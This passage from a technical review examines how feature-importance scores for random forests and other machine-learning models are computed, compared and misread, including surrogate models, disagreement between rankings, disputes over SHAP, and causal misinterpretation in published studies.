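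These results clearly favor Local MDI+, but mostly for finding which features predict the outcome. Remove-and-retrain favors methods that pick predictive features, and Local MDI+ fits new regressions to the outcomes, so it has an advantage in this test over a method that only describes the existing forest. The test also trains on cases with most features set to their averages and then predicts unaltered cases, so part of the result may depend on how well each forest predicts after that change.

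A case study on house prices in Miami comes closer to showing that local scores capture differences between groups. Liang and colleagues sorted houses into clusters with similar local scores and fitted a separate linear regression in each. The error was about 40% lower than with one regression for all the houses. Several regressions usually fit better than one, so the comparison with other local methods is more informative. Clusters based on Local MDI+ consistently had the lowest error in that comparison.

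### Recovering interactions and their direction

A single importance score doesn't show which features act together or whether high or low values matter. Vuk, Ihlo and Behr (2026) try to recover both in *Provable Recovery of Locally Important Signed Features and Interactions from Random Forest*. Their method follows the path a case takes through each tree and records each feature with the direction of its first split, such as "age, low". It ignores splits that barely reduce impurity. A combination such as "age low, prior offences high" counts as important for a case if it is common both on random paths through the whole forest and on the paths this case takes.

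As the sample grows, the method provably finds exactly the right combinations for a given case, provided that the average outcome is a sum of threshold rules, such as "add 2 if x1 is below 0.3 and x2 is below 0.6", that the features are independent and that no feature appears in two rules. These strong conditions exclude a smooth effect such as 3x. They also exclude the product of two signs, because any set of threshold rules that reproduces it must use the same features in more than one rule.

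In simulations with 20 features, the method generally ranked the rules that applied to a case above those that did not, while TreeSHAP did not separate them. This was a favourable test, because the data came from the kind of model the method assumes. Part of the difference also comes from how SHAP defines importance. If a rule adds 1 to the prediction for half the population, a case that doesn't satisfy it is half a point below average, and SHAP counts that effect too. For rules with four features, using information from a case's own paths sometimes made the ranking worse, because few training cases share such long paths.

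Their example with real data shows what a global ranking can hide. They trained a forest to predict whether 3,373 defendants had a high COMPAS score for violent reoffending. The forest's impurity importances were 202.5 for prior offences, 196.6 for age, 40.1 for ethnicity, 9.1 for the severity of the charge and 8.3 for gender. Two defendants had the same predicted probability of a high score, 84%. One was a 35-year-old woman with 13 prior offences, and according to the local scores, her prediction was mainly due to that number. The other was a 23-year-old man with only four, and his was due to the combination of youth and prior offences. The global ranking doesn't show this difference because it is the same for every defendant. These explanations apply to the forest that imitates COMPAS, not to the COMPAS formula itself.

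### Replacing the forest with a simpler model

A second model that people can read gives a more complete account of a forest than a ranking does. A surrogate model is a simple model trained on the forest's predictions instead of the true outcomes. Rule extraction builds a short list of if-then rules, often from the paths in the trees. For the flag model, a surrogate tree that splits once on the flag and predicts x1 in one leaf and 4 · x2 in the other would reproduce every prediction. A linear surrogate, 0.95 · x1 + 0.2 · x2, would account for only 54% of the variance.

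In *Interpreting Random Forests* (2026), Mairhöfer, Krause and colleagues compared 12 such methods in 11 simulations, each repeated 100 times, and on 67 public data sets. They checked how closely each method reproduced the forest's predictions and, separately, whether it used the same features. SLIM, which builds a small tree with a simple additive model in each leaf, matched the forest's predictions most closely on 23 of the 28 data sets with numerical outcomes. For categorical outcomes, the rule-extraction method inTrees had the best average rank. These results only compare the methods with each other and don't measure how closely the best one matched the forest. The forests had a minimum node size of 10% of the training cases, which is unusually large and probably made them easier to imitate.

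Methods that predicted like the forest did not always use features like it. In a simulation where the outcome depended on whether two features differed, the rule method RuleFit came closest to the forest's predictions but used features quite differently. In another simulation, much like the flag example, one feature determined which three of six others mattered. There, the most typical tree from the forest matched the forest's use of features best and its predictions worst.

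The simulations also recorded which relevant and irrelevant features each method used. In one simulation with 8 relevant and 92 irrelevant features, the linear surrogate typically used all 8 relevant features and about 22 irrelevant ones. The most typical tree used all 100. Node harvest, which combines overlapping rules, used 7 relevant features and no irrelevant ones. It was therefore the best guide to which features matter in the data, but not necessarily to which features the forest uses. The forest's trees may well split on irrelevant features, and someone auditing the forest would want to know about those splits.

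More complete explanations are harder to read. The most compact method for numerical outcomes needed only three or four decisions, while node harvest needed up to about 100 components and the most typical tree had up to 671 splits. A list of 100 overlapping rules is hardly easier to understand than the forest, and many readers would find a ranking and a few plots more useful.

### Rankings as a screening tool

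One number per feature may be enough for people who use a ranking to decide which of 200 measurements to keep, rather than to reproduce the predictions. The mathematics supports this use when the features are independent. *Variance-based global sensitivity analysis of numerical models using R* (2022) describes the same practice for simulation models, where analysts fix an input at a constant value if its total Sobol index is close to zero.

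If a model fits perfectly, dropping a feature and switching to the best model without it raises the mean squared error by exactly half the feature's permutation importance. Dropping several features raises the error by at most half the sum of their scores. Low scores therefore guarantee a small loss, whatever the shapes of the features' effects and however the features interact. The guarantee holds only if the score includes joint effects, which first-order indices leave out. The flag in the flag model has a first-order index of zero, so an analyst who screened by that index would drop it and lose 46% of the variance of the predictions.

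The guarantee also concerns only the average error. Suppose a model with the same three features also adds a standard normal feature w to the prediction, but only for one case in a thousand. The permutation importance of w is 0.002, and dropping it raises the mean squared error by 0.001, too little for anyone to notice across a population. Among the cases where w applies, it raises the mean squared error by 1. A hospital might accept this error when forecasting how many beds it will need, but not when deciding how to treat one of those patients.

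## What published uses of importance rankings show

When researchers publish an importance ranking from real data, usually nobody knows the correct order. They can still compare the ranking with those from other methods or models, check it against existing knowledge, or see whether it helps with a later task. Each check catches only some errors.

### Software defects: several methods, several rankings

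Software engineers train classifiers to predict which files in a project contain defects, then use the feature-importance rankings to decide what to test or avoid. *The impact of feature importance methods on the interpretation of defect classifiers* (Rajbahadur, Wang and colleagues, 2021) describes two earlier studies that reached opposite conclusions. Zimmermann and Nagappan tested the coefficients of a logistic regression and reported a strong relationship between social network metrics and defects. Premraj and Herzig also used logistic regression but scored the features by another method, and found the relationship negligible. A reader cannot tell whether the data or the scoring method caused the contradiction.

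Of the 29 software engineering studies that Rajbahadur and colleagues surveyed, only four gave a reason for their choice of importance method, and 14% did not name the method.

To see how much the choice matters, they compared rankings on 18 data sets, after removing strongly correlated features. They used five kinds of classifier: penalised logistic regression, a neural network, a single tree, a random forest and boosted trees. They trained each on 100 bootstrap samples and ranked the features by permutation importance, by SHAP and by the score built into the classifier's software.

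For the same classifier, permutation importance and SHAP usually ranked the same feature first, and the median overlap of their top three features was above 0.75 on all but two data sets. The built-in scores often differed from both, and for the single tree and the neural network they usually had a different top feature.

The built-in scores also disagreed with each other. The five classifiers did not all have the same top feature on any of the 18 data sets, and the highest overlap between their top threes was 0.40. This strict measure counts only features that appear in all five lists, so if four classifiers share a top feature and the fifth has another, the overlap is 0. Each built-in score also belongs to a different classifier, so some of the disagreement may come from real differences between the models, as in the freight study. Comparing the SHAP rankings of the five classifiers would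 help to separate these differences from those caused by the scoring methods.

Rajbahadur and colleagues attribute disagreement between rankings to interactions between features. They simulated 1,500 cases with 11 features, five of which affected the outcome, with coefficients of 20, 10, 5, 2.5 and 0.5. Every method ranked the same three features first, in the right order. When they added the product of each pair of these three features to the formula, SHAP and permutation importance still agreed, but the overlap between the built-in scores fell from 1 to 0, both for the top feature and for the top three.

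The added interactions alone are a doubtful explanation for the drop in overlap. The three products have a combined variance of 3, compared with 531.5 for the original terms, so they make up about 0.6% of the signal and should hardly affect a ranking. A single fragile score could have caused the whole drop, because one classifier with three unusual top features is enough to bring the overlap to 0.

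Their remedy was a filter that keeps features correlated with the outcome but not with each other. It brought the built-in scores closer to SHAP and permutation importance, but on only four data sets did the five built-in scores agree on the top feature where they had not before. The filter removes features rather than interactions, and shorter lists agree more easily, since the top-three overlap is always 1 when only three features are left. Their simpler advice, to name the importance method and use the same one when repeating a study, is sound whatever caused the disagreement.

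SHAP and permutation importance agreed well, but both can make the same extrapolation errors, so their agreement does not show that either was right. Removing the correlated features beforehand made such errors less likely here than in many other tables.

### Electrospinning: one data set, 21 models

Electrospinning uses an electric field to draw a polymer solution into very thin fibres. Mahdian, Ender and Pardy (2026), in *Cross-Model Consistency of Feature Importance in Electrospinning*, asked which of four settings matters most for fibre diameter. They trained 21 models, including linear models, tree ensembles and neural networks, on the same 96 experiments and ranked the settings in each model by mean absolute SHAP value.

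Solution concentration came first in every model. Mahdian and colleagues report the average and standard deviation of each setting's rank, and together these numbers determine how often each setting took each place:

| Setting | First | Second | Third | Last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solution concentration | 21 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Flow rate | 0 | 10 | 3 | 8 |
| Applied voltage | 0 | 9 | 3 | 9 |
| Distance to the collector | 0 | 2 | 15 | 4 |

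They call concentration fully robust, distance moderately stable, and flow rate and voltage dependent on the model. The last label is clearly right, since a researcher using only one model could have ranked flow rate second or last, depending on the model. But distance looks stable mainly because it usually ranked between two settings that kept swapping positions.

Overall, the models agreed no more than they would if they all ranked concentration first and ordered the other three features at random. Random ordering of those three would give an expected Spearman correlation of 0.6 between two models. The actual average was 0.584, which Mahdian and colleagues describe as moderate agreement. The average agreement on the top three features, 0.778, is also exactly what random ordering would give.

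Some of the disagreement may come from poor models. The tree ensembles explained nearly 90% of the variance in fibre diameter, while the neural networks performed worse and less consistently across test folds. The comparison nevertheless gave all 21 rankings equal weight. Repeating it with only the accurate models would show whether the data support more than one order of importance.

Even unanimous agreement among models is weak evidence when they all learn from the same data. In a sample of 96 cases, a useless feature has about a 5% chance of a correlation with the outcome stronger than 0.2 in either direction. If that happens, most of the 21 models may learn the accidental pattern. They may also learn a pattern caused by a measurement error or an unmeasured cause. Training more models helps show whether a result depends on the type of model, but it adds no information about fibres.

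The ranking also depends on the range of settings tested. Concentration varied from 8% to 12% by weight. If the experimenters had tried only 9% and 10%, its effect on the predictions would probably have been smaller, and so would its SHAP score. The better reason to believe that concentration matters comes from outside these 96 experiments. Concentration controls the solution's viscosity and how far the polymer chains tangle, which affect how the jet stretches.

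Agreement between two boosting algorithms is an even weaker check than agreement among 21 varied models. In *Association of NT-proBNP/LVEF with angiographic coronary disease burden in acute myocardial infarction* (2026), the SHAP rankings from XGBoost and CatBoost had a Spearman correlation of 0.978. Algorithms this similar, trained on the same patients, would probably agree even if those patients were unusual.

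### The dispute over ground truth

In 2025, Yoshiyasu Takefuji began a dispute in several journals about whether researchers should use SHAP and tree importances to draw scientific conclusions. *Reevaluating feature importance in machine learning* (Takefuji, 2025) criticised a water research paper for relying on SHAP. In this letter, Takefuji argues that SHAP inherits the biases of the model it explains, and that no ground truth exists for checking the scores. He recommends calculating Spearman's and Kendall's rank correlations between each feature and the outcome, with p-values.

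The study that introduced CircRM, a tool that detects chemical modifications in circular RNA, used SHAP to find which features of the sequence predicted those modifications. Oka, Takemura and Takefuji (2026), in *Addressing biases and limitations in feature attribution for circRNA modification profiling*, objected that accurate predictions do not validate a ranking. They warned that boosted trees may favour continuous features, such as position in the genome, over sparse yes-or-no features that describe the sequence. They said this could happen in CircRM, which combines continuous signal measurements with sequence indicators.

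In *Response to “Addressing biases and limitations in feature attribution”*, the CircRM team (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) replied that the objection described the wrong model. They had trained one model on the signal measurements to detect modifications and a separate one on sequence features to study importance, and had applied SHAP only to the second. They also said they had used SHAP to explore which features the predictions depended on, not to prove biological causes.

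The reply answers the point about signal measurements, but not the general concern about bias. Two of the highly ranked features were a relative position and a distance, which can take many values. If the second model also contained yes-or-no features, its trees could still have favoured the continuous ones. Li, Chen and colleagues add that SHAP is widely used, but wide use is not evidence that this ranking is correct.

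Neither letter includes new data. Either side could have tested the claim by retraining the second model on shuffled outcomes, or by generating modifications from a known rule and checking whether SHAP recovered it.

Gu and Zhang (2025), in *Response to [Reassessing Machine Learning Techniques for Electrocatalyst Design]*, suggest tests of this kind in their reply to a similar letter about fuel cells. They agree that real data have no definitive ground truth for importance, but say that synthetic data and domain knowledge can reduce the risk of misinterpretation. They point out that the fuel cell study had compared SHAP with several other methods and run new experiments. The experiments are the strongest part of this defence, because they could have contradicted the model.

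The lack of ground truth is a good reason for caution, but it does not favour rank correlations over SHAP, because the true importances are also unknown when an analyst uses Spearman correlation. An analyst can still know which quantity a score estimates, and the recommended alternatives estimate a different quantity from SHAP.

Spearman correlation measures how consistently the outcome rises or falls with one feature, ignoring the others. In the earlier example, the outcome was X1 plus noise, and X2 had a correlation of 0.9 with X1. If the noise has a variance of 1, the Spearman correlations with the outcome are 0.69 for X1 and 0.62 for X2. Both correctly measure association, but an auditor who used them to learn which features the model f = X1 uses would wrongly conclude that it uses X2. Spearman correlation is also zero for both coins in the two-coin example, and for a feature whose high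 and low values raise the outcome equally. A p-value only adds whether an association is stronger than chance would explain.

Highly variable gene selection, also discussed in the letters on RNA and fuel cells, ranks features by their variance without using the outcome. Recording height in centimetres instead of metres multiplies its variance by 10,000, so a change of units can move height to the top of the ranking. Such a ranking may help discard genes that hardly vary, but it cannot show which genes are related to a disease.

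### Testing the recommended alternatives

Oka and Takefuji (2026), in *Revisiting AI Interpretability in Precision Oncology*, compared seven ranking methods on data from 705 breast cancer patients, with 1,936 features each. For each method, they removed the top feature, repeated the analysis and checked whether the next 19 features kept exactly the same order. The order stayed the same for Spearman correlation and the variance ranking, but changed for linear regression, LASSO (a linear regression that drops weak features), the random forest, XGBoost and principal component analysis.

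As Oka and Takefuji acknowledge, the two methods had to pass this test because they score each feature separately from the others. A ranking of how much a model relies on each feature should often fail it, because a model retrained without one feature relies more on whichever features can replace it.

They also trained a random forest on each method's top 20 features to predict which patients had died. The variance ranking's features gave the highest accuracy, 88.6%, compared with 88.0% for those from the forest's own ranking. Predicting that every patient survived would have been 86.7% accurate. Of the 94 patients who died, the model identified 22.6% using the variance ranking's features and 20.4% using the forest's, a difference of about two patients.

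The top 20 lists from the two recommended methods shared only one feature, ADH1B. They cannot both be the right list of important features, although each can be a correct answer to a different question. Oka and Takefuji also apply biological knowledge inconsistently. They criticise XGBoost for selecting PLIN1, which probably reflects fatty tissue around the tumour, but praise a Spearman list that also contains it.

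Rankings that ignore the outcome can select features that have little connection to it. *Multi-Feature Classification of Displacement Alarm Causes Using IoT-Based Slope Monitoring Sensor Data* (2026) tested three such rankings on 85 features for landslide alarms, checking whether the selected features grouped the alarms by cause. On a scale where 0 is random grouping and 1 is perfect, these rankings scored within 0.1 of zero, apart from one result of 0.18. A ranking that used the causes scored 0.58 to 0.62 with 5 to 10 features. The largest variation in the sensor data had little to do with what triggered the alarms.

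Using such methods to confirm a SHAP ranking can create false confidence. In *Machine learning models for risk prediction of diabetic retinopathy*, Li, Hu and colleagues (2026) used SHAP to rank 51 features for predicting an eye disease caused by diabetes. Diabetes history came first, followed by age, pulse pressure, near vision in the left eye, and height. The researchers compared this ranking with factor analysis, a variance ranking and Spearman correlation, and concluded that the main features were stable and reliable determinants of risk.

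The paper's results do not support this conclusion. Only two of the five top SHAP features appear in the table that compares the methods. One feature counts as important partly because of a factor loading of 0.107, which is below the paper's threshold of 0.3. The reported Spearman correlations, such as the one between body mass index and blood pressure, are between features rather than with the disease. The variance ranking seems to use standardised values, which all have a variance of about 1, so its order is almost meaningless. Diabetes history ranked first, but the population included people without diabetes, who by definition cannot have the disease.

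### Falls: a ranking used to build a simpler model

In *Explainable AI to Guide the Design of Interpretable Prediction Models From High-Dimensional Data*, Yan (2026) took a more practical approach and tried to improve a Cox model, a standard regression that predicts when an event will occur and has coefficients doctors can read. The data covered 220,341 people aged 50 or older in the Lothian region of Scotland, of whom 8,489 had a fall or related injury within a year.

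Yan trained a random survival forest, which predicts the time to an event, and used its SHAP values to suggest changes to the Cox model. The suggested changes were to drop 15 of the 59 features, to allow curved effects for age, frailty, body mass index and local deprivation, and to let the effect of age depend on stroke, osteoporosis, frailty and use of certain diuretics.

The study measured accuracy with the C-index, the share of comparable pairs of people in which the person who fell earlier had the higher predicted risk. Random guessing gives a C-index of 0.5.

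| Model | C-index | Parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline, 59 features | 0.715 | 73 |
| With SHAP suggestions | 0.719 | 70 |
| Baseline, all 409 features | 0.713 | 423 |
| With SHAP suggestions | 0.722 | 129 |

With 59 features, the changes put about four more pairs in every thousand in the correct order. The 95% confidence interval was 1 to 7 pairs per thousand, so the improvement is probably real but small. With all 409 features, the gain was larger and the model needed less than a third of the parameters. The predicted risks also became less exaggerated.

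This is good evidence that the suggestions were useful, but it does not test whether SHAP described the forest correctly. Yan fitted the new Cox model to the actual falls and judged it on held-out patients. Allowing a curve for age would improve that model if risk rises faster in old age, even if the forest had learned a different curve or SHAP had described it wrongly. A perfect SHAP description of a bad forest could also lead to bad suggestions.

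The comparison also does not show that SHAP was needed. The baseline with all 409 features had 423 parameters, and removing 304 features by almost any sensible method might have reduced its overfitting. A better test would compare SHAP with other ways of choosing the same number of features, curves and interactions. Testing whether the SHAP values are faithful to the forest would require changing the forest's inputs and checking whether its predictions respond as those values imply.

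The study also used more than a ranking, which could have suggested features to drop but not the curves or interactions.

### Reading importance as cause

Some papers draw conclusions about the world directly from a model's importance scores. *An Ensemble Learning Approach to Improving Prediction of Case Duration* (2023), a study of spine surgery, argues that if a model predicts well, its important features may matter to the actual surgical outcome. This is a reasonable hypothesis, but a model can also predict well from features that occur alongside an outcome without causing it.

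*The factors associated with the modified Fisher grade* (2024) treats an XGBoost importance chart as a list of top risk factors. The grade describes how much blood a CT scan shows after a brain haemorrhage. One listed factor is the time between the start of the bleeding and the first scan. Blood becomes harder to see on CT as days pass, so the delay may affect what the scan shows rather than how much the patient bled.

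A feature can help predict an outcome without causing it. *Glucocorticoid-centered drug spectrum of non-jaw osteonecrosis* (2026) trained a boosted model on 144,522 side-effect reports to predict which ones concerned bone death outside the jaw. The most important feature was whether a consumer had sent the report, followed by whether a lawyer had, and then steroid use. Lawyers may file reports when patients sue, which would make their involvement predictive even though it does not cause bone death. The study correctly describes the result as a check of internal consistency that identifies predictive features rather than mechanisms.

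EGU's *what machine learning can and cannot tell us about floods* (2026) similarly warns that a flood model may use latitude and longitude to distinguish regions with different climates or soils, although the coordinates do not directly affect flooding.

Some rankings are not worth interpreting, even when they come with a warning. *Telemedicine use among physicians in the German outpatient sector* (2026) advises caution about its SHAP importances, but they come from a model with an AUC of 0.53, barely better than guessing. Such a ranking can at most describe patterns that fail to predict new cases. *Hematological Versus Clinical Predictors of Tumor Grade in Endometrial Cancer* (2026) is more careful. It checks SHAP against permutation importance and states that the scores are properties of the fitted model, not of the underlying biology.

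These examples show that causal misreadings occur, but not how common they are. The two available reviews of published practice don't count how many papers treated a ranking as causal or tested its stability. One covers the 29 software studies. The other, *Assessing supervised machine learning practice in urban water networks*, covers more than 100 papers and found that fewer than 25% reported methods for explaining models and measuring uncertainty.

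Published papers also don't show how readers interpret the rankings. A reader may see a list of causes even when the caption is careful. Measuring this would require user studies in which data scientists see an importance chart for a model whose behaviour the researchers know, and then predict what happens when a feature changes. There is much less evidence on how people read these charts than on how the scores behave.
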